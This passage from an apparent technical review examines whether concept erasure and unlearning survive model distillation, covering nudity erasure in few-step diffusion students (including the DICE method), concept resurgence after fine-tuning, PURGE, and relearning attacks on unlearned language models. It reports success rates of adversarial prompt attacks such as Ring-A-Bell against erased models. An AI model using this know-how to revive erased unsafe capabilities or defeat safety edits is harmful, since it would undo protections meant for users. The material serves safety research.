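Luo and colleagues call this bias amplification via distillation, but reduced variety could produce much of it. If the people in a student's eight images for "a nurse" look more alike than those in the teacher's, the proportions move away from the statistics even if the student's stereotypes are no stronger. A separate measure, which rises when a model links flattering descriptions to one group and unflattering ones to another, fits this explanation for two of the students. It was 62.5 for SDXL, 62.6 for Turbo and 62.8 for LCM, but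 65.7 for Lightning. *FAIntbench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also ranked SDXL above its three students, but it has the same lead author, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Erasing nudity after distillation

A developer who has only the few-step student has to erase the concept from that model directly. Ziv and Sharif applied the same erasure methods to teachers and students, after searching for the best strength and learning rate. SPEED, the one method not described earlier, refines UCE's direct calculation of new weights. The table gives the remaining NudeNet rate, with the relative reduction in brackets:

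| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% (−66%) | 15.0% (−53%) | 5.7% (−78%) | 8.4% (−74%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (−39%) | 29.9% (−7%) | 8.2% (−68%) | 16.3% (−50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (−24%) | 22.5% (−30%) | 21.1% (−18%) | 27.8% (−15%) |
| SPEED | 22.4% (−8%) | 28.9% (−10%) | 22.8% (−11%) | 30.8% (−6%) |

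Every method leaves more nudity in the student than in the teacher, partly because the student starts with a higher rate. Measured by relative reduction, which accounts for this, the methods that train the model step by step are still less effective on the student. EraseAnything removes 39 per cent of the unsafe images from SD3.5 Large and almost none from Turbo. ESD's effectiveness drops less, and hardly at all on the lightly distilled FLUX SCFM.

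UCE and SPEED are exceptions. They are weak on every model, but they remove a slightly larger share on Turbo than on its teacher. Neither uses the model's velocity predictions, while ESD and EraseAnything use them to build their training targets. This difference suggests that few-step distillation has changed something in the predictions that ESD and EraseAnything rely on. The concept can still be removed from these students, since an erasure adapter trained on the teacher and moved to the student worked better than erasing the concept from the student directly.

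### Three diagnostics

Ziv and Sharif considered three possible causes. The first was that distillation and erasure might require opposite changes to the weights. To test this, they began SCFM distillation of FLUX Dev and SD3.5 Large and regularly computed two gradients for the same LoRA weights, one from the distillation loss and one from the ESD loss for "nudity". A cosine near −1 between them would mean that each distillation step undid some of the erasure. The average cosine at different noise levels was between −0.016 and 0.011, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

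This makes a direct conflict unlikely, but the evidence is limited. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The test also covered only the first eighth of training and only SCFM, not the adversarial methods behind Turbo and Schnell, the models on which ESD loses more of its effect. The result is consistent with inheritance, because a copied ability to draw nudity is likely to survive if training for speed barely pushes the weights along the direction that erases it.

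The students might also react more strongly to small changes. Ziv and Sharif added noise to 500 real images, made several tiny random changes $\Delta_i$ to each noisy input and recorded the largest relative effect on the predicted velocity:

$$\max_i\frac{\|v(x_\sigma+\Delta_i)-v(x_\sigma)\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}$$

They then did the same with small changes to the weights. Turbo was 1.8 times as sensitive as its teacher to changes in the input and 2.3 times as sensitive to changes in the weights. Schnell was between four and five times as sensitive as FLUX Dev on both measures, and most sensitive when the input was almost pure noise. An erasure step that does little harm to the teacher could therefore do more harm to these students. But FLUX SCFM was about as sensitive as FLUX Dev, with ratios of 1.01 and 1.07, and EraseAnything also worked less well on it, so sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

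The third diagnostic concerns the direction that erasure follows. ESD pushes the model's prediction away from the concept, along the negative of

$$\delta=v(x_\sigma,c)-v(x_\sigma,\varnothing)$$

where $c$ is "nudity" and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt. Ziv and Sharif computed $\delta$ for students and full-step models on the same noisy images. The cosine between the two was 0.64 for FLUX SCFM, 0.30 for Turbo and 0.07 for Schnell, which correspond to angles of about 50, 73 and 86 degrees. The students' $\delta$ was also longer, by a factor of about 1.4 for FLUX SCFM, 1.2 to 3.9 for Turbo and 2 to 5 for Schnell. Schnell's angle is the hardest to interpret, because the comparison is with FLUX Dev, which may not be its teacher.

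Ziv and Sharif trace the distortion largely to built-in guidance. A student like Turbo learns to give the guided prediction in a single pass. With $v^*$ and $\delta^*$ for the teacher and $\omega$ for the guidance scale in the student's weights,

$$v(x_\sigma,c)\approx v^*(x_\sigma,\varnothing)+\omega\,\delta^*$$

If the student's prediction without a prompt stayed the same as the teacher's, the student's $\delta$ would be $\omega\delta^*$, which is longer but points in the same direction. Built-in guidance can therefore explain the extra length but not, by itself, the rotation. Consistent with this, raising FLUX Dev's guidance from 1 to 3.5 made its $\delta$ 3.6 times as long but increased its cosine with Schnell's $\delta$ only from 0.055 to 0.068.

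The rotation more likely comes from the prediction without a prompt. Few-step training doesn't train this prediction directly, but it changes the weights that both predictions share. Even a small drift would matter, because $\delta$ is a small difference between two large predictions. FLUX Dev's predictions have a length of roughly 700, while $\delta$ has a length of 64. If one prediction drifted by 10 per cent in a direction unrelated to nudity, $\delta$ would turn by almost 50 degrees, and much of what ESD changes in the model would be unrelated to nudity.

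The extra length may do less harm. In the earlier numerical example, the teacher predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and $\omega$ was 7.5. A student with this guidance built in predicts 2.45 for the prompt, so its $\delta$ is 2.25 and its ESD target is $0.2-2.25=-2.05$. The edited teacher also reached −2.05 once the sampler applied guidance. The longer $\delta$ therefore gives the same final result, though training has to move the student's prediction much further. One of Ziv and Sharif's experiments supports this. They ran EraseAnything on FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM, which accept the guidance scale as an input, at a scale of 1, where $\delta$ is short. Erasure became worse, with the unsafe rate rising from 8.2 to 13.8 per cent for FLUX Dev and from 16.3 to 26.3 per cent for FLUX SCFM.

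Ziv and Sharif present the three diagnostics as correlations rather than a full causal account. The rotated direction is the most convincing, because it is specific to methods that use $\delta$ and appears even in FLUX SCFM, though more mildly.

### DICE

Their own erasure method, Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE), needs only the finished student. It trains a LoRA correction on the sum

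$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DICE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\lambda_{\text{att}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}+\lambda_{\text{keep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The ESD loss is the usual one. The attention loss, which comes from EraseAnything, adds up how much attention the network's text and image positions pay to the word for the concept and pushes the total down. It doesn't depend on $\delta$, so it still works when $\delta$ points the wrong way. The last loss preserves the student's behaviour by output matching, with a frozen copy of the unedited student, $\theta^*$, as the teacher:

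$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=\left\|v_\theta(x_\sigma,c)-v_{\theta^*}(x_\sigma,c)\right\|^2$$

This loss is zero at the start and grows only as the edit changes the student's predictions. The ordinary flow-matching loss would start above zero, because a few-step student no longer predicts the difference between noise and image. Training on that loss would pull the student away from its distilled behavior even before erasure had changed anything.

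In the published formula, $c$ is the prompt for the unwanted concept in all three losses, so preservation and erasure pull the same prediction in opposite directions. Leaving the attention loss aside, they balance at

$$v_\theta(x_\sigma,c)=v_{\theta^*}(x_\sigma,\varnothing)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{keep}}-\eta}{1+\lambda_{\text{keep}}}\,\delta$$

When $\eta=1$ (the value Ziv and Sharif used) and $\lambda_{\text{keep}}$ is below 1, the student still moves past its unprompted prediction, but not as far as under ESD alone. The preservation loss limits the edit, which is useful in a model that reacts strongly to small changes.

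DICE also makes its noisy inputs differently from ESD. ESD runs the model partway through its own sampling steps. With a one-step schedule, the only possible input is pure noise, where $\delta$ is most distorted and the aggressively distilled students are most sensitive. DICE instead has the frozen student generate a complete image of the concept, then mixes that image with fresh noise at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so training covers the whole path. Training takes 100 steps, about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

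In the table below, "previous best" is the lowest rate any of the other four methods reached on that student. The HPSv2 scores, which predict human preference, are for ordinary prompts at four steps.

| Student | NudeNet before | Previous best | DICE | Prompts with an unsafe image in five | HPSv2 before | HPSv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% | 12.3% | 0.2874 | 0.2830 |
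| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 17.0% | 0.2909 | 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 18.9% | 0.2781 | 0.2774 |

The improvement is largest on Turbo and Schnell, the students with the most distorted $\delta$. SD-Checker, the stricter detector, still flagged 43 per cent of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66 per cent. On I2P, where nudity was less common to begin with, ESD did slightly better than DICE on FLUX SCFM (1.75 against 1.84 per cent, as measured by NudeNet).

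The loss in quality is small at four steps. Turbo's HPSv2 score fell by 0.0044, slightly more than the 0.0031 gap between Turbo and its teacher. At one step, the score fell from 0.2551 to 0.2425, the lowest of any erasure method on that model.

Ziv and Sharif also removed DICE's two adaptations one at a time. When they used the ordinary flow-matching loss for preservation, the unsafe rate rose from 3.2 to 12.5 per cent on Turbo, but only from 5.3 to 6.0 per cent on FLUX SCFM. This fits the diagnosis, since FLUX SCFM is much closer to an ordinary flow-matching model. When they instead used inputs from the model's own sampling steps, the unsafe rate fell on both students, but the images became visibly worse. On these two students, at least, the new inputs help preserve image quality but don't strengthen erasure.

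Adversarial prompts still often got past DICE. Depending on the student, Ring-A-Bell produced unsafe images for 12 to 32 per cent of its prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for 27 to 50 per cent. DICE resisted both attacks better than the other methods on every student, but its lead over ESD was small on FLUX SCFM, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 50 per cent of the time against DICE and 55 per cent against ESD. The edited students evidently still contain much of what they need to generate nudity.

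### Forgetting during distillation

A developer who has the teacher can try to leave the concept out while making the student. Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD), the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a one-step generator without any real images. It compares scores, the gradients of the log-probability that correspond to noise predictions. The frozen teacher supplies the score $s_T$. A second network learns the score $s_G$ of the generator's own images, and training alternates between this network and the generator. For two classes or prompts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the basic loss is

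$$\mathcal{L}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb{E}\;w_t\left\|s_T(x_t,c_1,t)-s_G(x_t,c_2,t)\right\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy version of an image that the generator made for $c_2$, and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same class, this is ordinary distillation. To forget a class, SFD sets $c_2$ to that class and $c_1$ to a safe replacement, as an anchor prompt does in concept erasure. The generator minimises a weighted sum of the two versions. For the unwanted class, output matching therefore never uses the teacher's own response as a target. The copied weights remain a possible route, because the generator starts from the teacher's.

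On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues replaced airplanes with automobiles. A classifier failed to recognise an airplane in 99.6 per cent of the images that the student made for the airplane class, compared with 98.5 per cent for a model retrained without airplanes and 91.2 per cent for ESD on the original model. The student's FID on the other nine classes was 5.35, against 7.94 for the retrained model, which took 1,000 steps per image. The classifier test covers only images made from the airplane label, so it does not show whether the student could still draw an airplane by other means.

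The nudity result for Stable Diffusion comes from a two-stage variant, which starts from a finished one-step student and then applies the combined loss. It lowered the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 26.9 to 11.0 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for ESD on the many-step model. CLIP similarity to the prompts fell from 31.23 to 30.25. This is good evidence that a one-step student can be made to generate much less nudity, but not that forgetting works better during distillation than afterwards. The best evidence for that comes from CIFAR-10, where the single-stage method ended with better forgetting and image quality than the two-stage variant, although the two-stage variant forgot faster, after about 1,500 steps of fine-tuning.

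Inverse Distillation Unlearning, the method of Leonov and colleagues, needs examples of the unwanted content, whereas SFD needs a label or prompt that names it. Automobiles and trucks make up a fifth of CIFAR-10. To make the student forget them, training mixes one part of real automobile and truck images with four parts of the student's images and makes the mixture match what the teacher learned. If the student also generates automobiles or trucks, the mixture contains too many, so the student learns to supply only the other eight classes. With a score-based teacher, automobiles fell to 1.1 per cent of the student's images and trucks to 1.3 per cent. The FID was 3.15, compared with 2.82 for a student distilled from a teacher trained without either class. This comparison is fairer than the one for SFD because both models are one-step students.

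Using this method on explicit content would require a collection of explicit images. Leonov and colleagues tested it only on small images, without prompts. In their longer runs with flow-matching models, the type behind FLUX and SD3.5, the forgotten classes disappeared early but could become more frequent again after roughly 20,000 updates.

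## Distilling a teacher that has been edited

A developer can edit the teacher before or after making the student. Suppose a company releases a few-step student in spring and erases nudity from the teacher in summer. The student has its own weights, so it continues to produce nudity. The company could run an erasure method on the student as well, although these methods tend to leave more nudity in a student than in its teacher. It could also distil a new student from the edited teacher, but that requires another distillation run, and the new student may still be less safe than its teacher.

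### Passing a deletion on to an existing student

With classifiers, a developer can arrange the training in advance so that later deletions carry over to the student with little computation. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) does this with a system called PURGE. It extends an earlier method, SISA, which deletes training examples from a single model. SISA splits the training data into shards and trains a separate network on each, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint after each one. The finished model averages the networks' predictions. To delete an image, the developer retrains only the network that was trained on it, starting from the checkpoint saved just before the image was added.

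Ordinary distillation breaks this separation. If every part of the student learns from the averaged output of the whole teacher, every part learns indirectly from every image the teacher was trained on, so deleting one image requires retraining the entire student. PURGE avoids this by assigning each part of the student its own group of teacher parts.

For example, if a teacher has 32 parts and a student has eight, each student part learns from four teacher parts. PURGE divides each student part's data into four chunks. For the student part that learns from teacher parts 1 to 4, teacher part 1 labels the first chunk alone, parts 1 and 2 label the second, and so on until all four label the last. If someone asks to delete an image that teacher part 3 learned from, the developer updates part 3, relabels the third and fourth chunks, and retrains the student part from the checkpoint before the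 third chunk. The other seven student parts stay as they are.

With $N$ student parts, $c$ teacher parts for each of them and $r$ slices per chunk, retraining the student is faster than starting again by an average factor of

$$N\cdot\frac{6c^2r+6c}{4c^2r+3cr+3c-r+3}$$

The fraction is at least 1, and it equals 1 when $c=1$. In the example, with one slice per chunk, it is 1.33 and the speed-up is about 10.7. A student with 32 parts would have a speed-up of 32, and Quan and colleagues measured about that on MNIST over 100 deletion requests. They didn't count the time needed to update the teacher or relabel the chunks.

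PURGE inherits SISA's exact guarantee that, after the update, the student has the same distribution as one trained without the deleted image from the beginning. The student is also about as accurate as one that uses plain SISA. With 32 parts in both teacher and student, PURGE reached 97.16 per cent on MNIST and 83.09 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, against 97.08 and 83.44 for plain SISA. Gradually growing the teacher group helps preserve accuracy. A single student part that learned from 32 teacher parts one at a time lost 7.35 points on SVHN, compared with 0.18 points under PURGE.

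To keep the guarantee, the developer must store many checkpoints and run every part of the student for each prediction. Accuracy also tends to fall as the number of parts rises, because each part has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, the 32-part teacher reached only 30.5 per cent accuracy and the 32-part students 26 to 27 per cent.

Quan and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their design doesn't carry over directly to a diffusion model distilled in one run. A single teacher influences all of that student's weights, so there is no unaffected part to keep. The student also usually starts from the teacher's weights, so even its earliest checkpoint contains what the teacher learned from the deleted images. A developer could build the teacher and student in parts from the outset, but would then have to run many diffusion networks at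 every sampling step, which would slow down a student meant to be fast.

Deleting images is also different from removing a concept. A model learns nudity or a painter's style from a great many training images. If 100 such images were spread at random over 32 teacher parts, probably only one or two parts would contain none of them, so nearly the whole system would need retraining. The developer would also have to find all the images. Even then, the developer is guaranteed only the model that filtered data would have produced, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity although its training data had been filtered.

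### Distilling an edited FLUX Dev

Ziv and Sharif tested whether editing the teacher first produces a safer student. They erased nudity from FLUX Dev with EraseAnything and distilled the edited model into a four-step student with SCFM. They compared this student with two others. For the first, they distilled the unedited FLUX Dev and then ran EraseAnything on the student. For the second, they trained the erasure on FLUX Dev and loaded the resulting LoRA adapter onto a student distilled from the unedited model.

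Each student is the sum of FLUX Dev's original weights $W$, a correction for speed and a correction for erasure. The students differ in what each correction was trained on:

| Student | Weights | Speed correction trained on | Erasure correction trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the edited teacher | $W+E+S'$ | The edited teacher | The original teacher |
| Erased after distillation | $W+S+E'$ | The original teacher | The student |
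| Given the teacher's adapter | $W+S+E$ | The original teacher | The original teacher |

(The first row assumes that the erasure correction stayed frozen during distillation, as the SCFM recipe implies.)

None of the students was as safe as the edited teacher, but the one with the transferred adapter came closest. NudeNet flagged 8.2 per cent of the edited teacher's images and 16.3 per cent of those from the student erased after distillation. Ziv and Sharif tabulate exact rates only for these two models and show the other two results in a bar chart. If the order they describe holds for the FLUX models alone, the rate for the student with the transferred adapter is between 8.2 and 16.3 per cent, and the rate for the student distilled from the edited teacher is at least as high.

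The order is informative because the student with the adapter and the student from the edited teacher contain the same erasure correction and differ only in whether the speed correction was trained with the erasure in place. If the student from the edited teacher is less safe, training the speed correction on top of the edit must have weakened the edit's effect. It is not obvious why SCFM would cause this, since its targets come from the edited teacher and the student itself. The difference could also be small enough to come from chance variation between distillation runs.

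The test covers one model family, one erasure method and one concept. For the SD3.5 pair, Ziv and Sharif compared the transferred adapter only with erasure after distillation, because repeating Turbo's adversarial training with an edited teacher would have taken too much computing power. Even with SCFM, distilling an edited teacher takes a lot of computing power, because every new concept requires another run. Transferring an adapter takes little, but it requires access to the teacher, a student with the same architecture and an erasure method that produces an adapter.

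Shirkavand and colleagues also erased nudity from a teacher before pruning and distilling it, but they didn't compare the student with one distilled from an unedited teacher, so we can't tell from their test how much of the edit survived.

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) also uses an edited model as a teacher, but its purpose is to remove concepts one after another. At each step, the student starts from the weights of the latest edited model, learns to drop one more concept, and matches that model's predictions on related concepts that should stay. The student has the same size and speed as its teacher, so this does not test compression, but in compression too the matching would have to cover the prompts on which behaviour is most likely to change. A developer who wants a student to learn an edit from the teacher's outputs would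 need prompts that trigger the edit, whereas the data for FLUX SCFM had been filtered to exclude explicit images.

### How much nudity a faithful student would still produce

The edited FLUX Dev still produced some unsafe images, so even a perfect copy would too. According to NudeNet, 25.5 per cent of prompts produced at least one unsafe image in five tries, and SD-Checker flagged 45.5 per cent of all the images. Incomplete erasure therefore explains why the students produced some nudity, but not why they produced more than the edited teacher.

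Part of the excess probably comes from running fewer steps. Ziv and Sharif found that cutting the edited FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 alone raised its rate to 10.0 per cent and its five-try rate to 30.8 per cent. The effect was weaker for SD3.5 Large edited with ESD, whose rate rose from 8.2 per cent with 28 steps to 8.6 per cent with 16.

The unedited models offer another way to estimate the effect. FLUX SCFM's rate was 1.28 times FLUX Dev's. If few-step generation raised the edited model's rate by the same ratio, a student that had kept the whole edit would have a rate of

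$$8.2\%\times1.28\approx10.5\%$$

A student at about 10 per cent would therefore look less safe than the edited teacher even though the edit had kept its full relative effect. The student erased after distillation is well above this level, at 16.3 per cent, so speed alone can't account for its result. It would be more useful to compare the student distilled from the edited teacher with 10.5 per cent than with 8.2 per cent.

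### What erasure leaves in the weights

Erasure could also stop a prompt from triggering the concept while leaving the ability to draw it in the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) raises this possibility because erasure methods train a model to stop producing the concept only for a limited set of prompts. This doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it for other prompts, or for the same prompts after the weights have changed slightly.

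Liu and Zhang tested this with ordinary fine-tuning, not distillation. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then briefly retrained the model on the erased object in one of two ways. One used example images. The other used no images and, as they describe it, strengthened what remained of the concept in the erased model's own predictions. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten:

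| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Retrained without images | Retrained with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

The results without images are the stronger evidence, because example images can teach a model the concept again. A model that no longer contained the concept of a garbage truck could hardly learn to draw one from its own predictions. After ESD, retraining the model on its own predictions brought garbage trucks back from 0 to 77.75 per cent, almost the original 78.75 per cent.

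Painters' styles also returned. CLIP similarity to a description of Van Gogh's style fell from 0.189 to 0.055 with ESD, then rose to 0.191 after retraining without images and to 0.492 after retraining with example images. For Caravaggio, retraining with example images raised the score to 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original model. Recovery of an old ability can't alone explain scores so far above the original.

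If an edited teacher keeps the concept in this way, a student that starts from its weights receives both the concept and the block. The student's safety then depends on whether the block survives training. But Liu and Zhang retrained their models specifically to restore the concept, which no distillation method does, so training unrelated to the concept is a closer parallel to distillation.

### Whether unrelated training revives the concept

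Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that erased concepts can return after a model is fine-tuned on unrelated material, an effect they called concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and some of them to version 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated images from the same domain, normally for 1,000 steps. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten others. This study did not involve distillation either.

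The table shows how often the erased content appeared in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning. The unsafe content includes hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, but not nudity. SHS and SalUn find the weights that matter most to a concept and retrain them. EraseDiff is a bilevel method, and MACE combines a direct edit like UCE's with LoRA training.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
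|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

(There is no figure for SDD on unsafe content because the erasure had already ruined the model's images.)

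Five of the methods lost much of their effect on most of the tasks where they had initially worked. Very little training can be enough to cause this. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, training on 50 images for 1,000 steps brought them back in 16 per cent of the test images, and training on 250 images for only 20 steps brought them back in 12 per cent. Resurgence increased with both the number of images and the number of steps. With ESD, it also rose sharply with the number of concepts erased at once, but the other methods did not show this pattern.

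The erased concept occasionally appeared when the prompt didn't ask for it. A model from which automobiles had been erased drew one when asked for an airplane, a concept it was supposed to keep. This happened on less than 1 per cent of 2,000 prompts, and with four of the seven methods.

UCE held up best, even under a harder test. LoRA fine-tuning brought nothing back, so Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all the weights. They suggest that UCE is more durable because it directly maps the words for the concept to something more general, such as "a celebrity". Training on unrelated images is unlikely to change that mapping much. UCE-erased objects did return in Liu and Zhang's experiments, but there the training targeted the erased concept. The two results are compatible because a concept can remain in the weights and stay hidden through a good deal of unrelated training. UCE's stability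 is less useful for unsafe content, because UCE removed so little of it to begin with.

### Why distillation may differ from fine-tuning

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a linear model, which helps to show how far their result applies to distillation. The model predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, where $W$ is a matrix, and a concept is erased if $W$ produces no output along the directions that represent it. They prove that if the new data overlap with these directions, fine-tuning makes the model produce some output along them again, and that the change is larger along directions in which the new data vary little.

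The gradient of the ordinary denoising loss can be worked out exactly for this model. With $\Sigma_t$ for the average of $x_tx_t^\top$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, it is

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2=2\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

$W$ contributes nothing along the erased directions, so the gradient there is $-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. It is nonzero whatever the training images are, because the model must learn to predict the added noise, which has components along the erased directions too. Denoising training therefore works against the edit from the first step. The same gradient would act on a model that had never learned the concept, so the linear model explains why the edit weakens but not why a particular celebrity's face comes back.

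In distillation, the edited teacher's prediction $W_Tx_t$ replaces the true noise as the target, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\|Wx_t-W_Tx_t\|^2=2\,(W-W_T)\,\Sigma_t$$

It is zero for a student that starts as a copy of the edited teacher. In the linear model, training the student only to match the teacher's outputs leaves the edit in place. Findings about concept resurgence therefore apply better to students whose loss includes the true noise, such as the pruned students of Shirkavand and colleagues, than to students that learn only from the teacher's predictions.

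FLUX SCFM is closer to the second kind, but it isn't a simple copy. It has to learn longer steps than its teacher takes, so its weights must change. It also trained on about 160,000 images, compared with the 250 that were enough to revive erased celebrities. The nearly perpendicular gradients of distillation and erasure that Ziv and Sharif measured suggest that learning to take longer steps doesn't directly undo an edit, but those measurements come from unedited models. In an edited teacher, the erasure loss is already near its minimum and its gradient is close to zero. For a change $\Delta$ in the weights, the loss then rises by about

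$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The damage depends on the curvature and on the size of the change, neither of which the angle between the gradients reveals. Small changes do little harm, but a long training run could still wear the edit away.

Distilling an edited teacher into a student with random initial weights could separate these effects. The student would learn only from the teacher's outputs, because it would have no copied weights to carry over the dormant concept or the block. None of the image students distilled from an edited teacher in these experiments started with random weights. This matters when comparing them with language models, where editing the teacher first has had the opposite result.

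## Language models distilled from an unlearned teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distilling an unlearned teacher made the unlearning harder to reverse in small language models. Their students started from random weights, and they measured how fast a removed ability returned in a relearning test.

### Matching a model that never learned Korean

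Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Lee and colleagues trained two such models with 100 million parameters each. The reference model learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, learned from the English alone. An unlearning method that removed Korean perfectly would turn the reference model into something like the oracle.

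The oracle then served as the teacher of two students. One started with the reference model's weights and the other with random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token $y$ after the text $x$. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every token, and for both students it fell almost to zero. The formerly bilingual student now predicted Korean as badly as the oracle.

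In the relearning test, the oracle and both students trained on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. Lee and colleagues repeated the test at ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student with copied weights regained Korean quickly, while the student with random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with 300-million-parameter models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

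The two students had the same teacher, the same training text and almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A made-up network with two weights in a row shows how this can happen. The first weight, $w$, detects a Korean pattern, and the second, $u$, turns the detection into a prediction, so the output for an input of 1 is $uw$. Suppose both students have $u=0$ and therefore output 0, but $w$ is 1 in the copied student and 0.1 in the fresh one. If relearning aims for an output of 1 and minimises half the squared error, the first gradient step of size $s$ raises $u$ by $sw$ and the output by

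$$sw^2$$

This is $s$ for the copied student and $0.01s$ for the fresh one. In the earlier two-number model, the copied style remained because no training input tested it. Here the Korean inputs do test the ability, but the loss is minimized once $u$ is zero, so $w$ remains.

Lee gives a similar explanation in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In his account, relearning reconnects inputs and outputs to internal structure that unlearning left intact. He says he has no formal argument that this must be true.

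### Distilling an unlearned teacher

A developer who had an oracle would not need unlearning. The practical version of the experiment therefore replaces the oracle with the reference model after ordinary unlearning, using one of three methods:

- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) minimises $-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$, so it makes predictions worse on the unwanted text while keeping them good on the rest.
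- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the probabilities on unwanted text towards uniform ones, and keeps the usual loss on the rest.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction, and holds the other activations close to their original values.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a student with the same architecture and random initial weights. They used all the original training data, including the Korean, and trained the student for as many steps as the original model. Only the unlearning stage needed labels, and these covered less than 0.01 per cent of the data.

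The Korean text stayed in the distillation data, so the teacher supplied a target for every Korean passage, but these targets carried almost no information about Korean. MaxEnt raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The models use Gemma's tokeniser, which has about 256,000 tokens, so the teacher's loss on Korean was very close to the $\ln 256{,}000\approx12.45$ that uniform guessing would give.

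With all three methods, and for both Korean and arithmetic, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned teacher. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

### Students that still relearned quickly

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The original model answered 87.5 per cent of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems. After unlearning with MaxEnt, these scores were 79.5 and 1.3 per cent, and after RMU they were 61.5 and 6.8 per cent. The student distilled from the RMU teacher resisted relearning better than its teacher but less well than the other students. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor balance between what it keeps and what it loses.

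This is plausible, but RMU also had a poor balance on language. Its mildest setting raised the English loss to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27, both far worse than MaxEnt's results. Yet Lee and colleagues single out only the arithmetic student as weak. A teacher's scores before distillation may therefore not reliably predict how well its student will resist.

A blog post with the same title as the paper describes a clearer failure. The researchers took a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and unlearned its ability to tell stories involving trees. A student distilled from it was vulnerable to relearning. They believe filtering the stories and training from scratch would have prevented this.

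In a preliminary test with the same kind of stories, Lee and colleagues filtered the unwanted material out of the distillation data, but the student still performed well on that material. The same filtering did work for Korean. One of the researchers explained the difference with an example in which a teacher has learned that a company has a data centre in each of two cities, and a filter removes every sentence that names the second. When a remaining sentence says where the company's data centre is, the teacher still gives the second city a high probability, and the student learns both locations from the teacher's outputs.

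Two other studies support the idea that a teacher can pass on knowledge even when the student's training data has been filtered. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some examples also learned memorised facts that had been held out of their training. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), students learned about domains absent from their training data, but often lost this knowledge when they moved on to another teacher.

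Korean is an unusually easy target because Korean and English passages rarely share a context. Stories with and without trees share most of their contexts, as do explicit and ordinary pictures of people. The TinyStories failure is a single informal result, but it may be a better guide than the Korean success to what would happen with nudity.

### UNDO

Training a student from random weights took about as much computation as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

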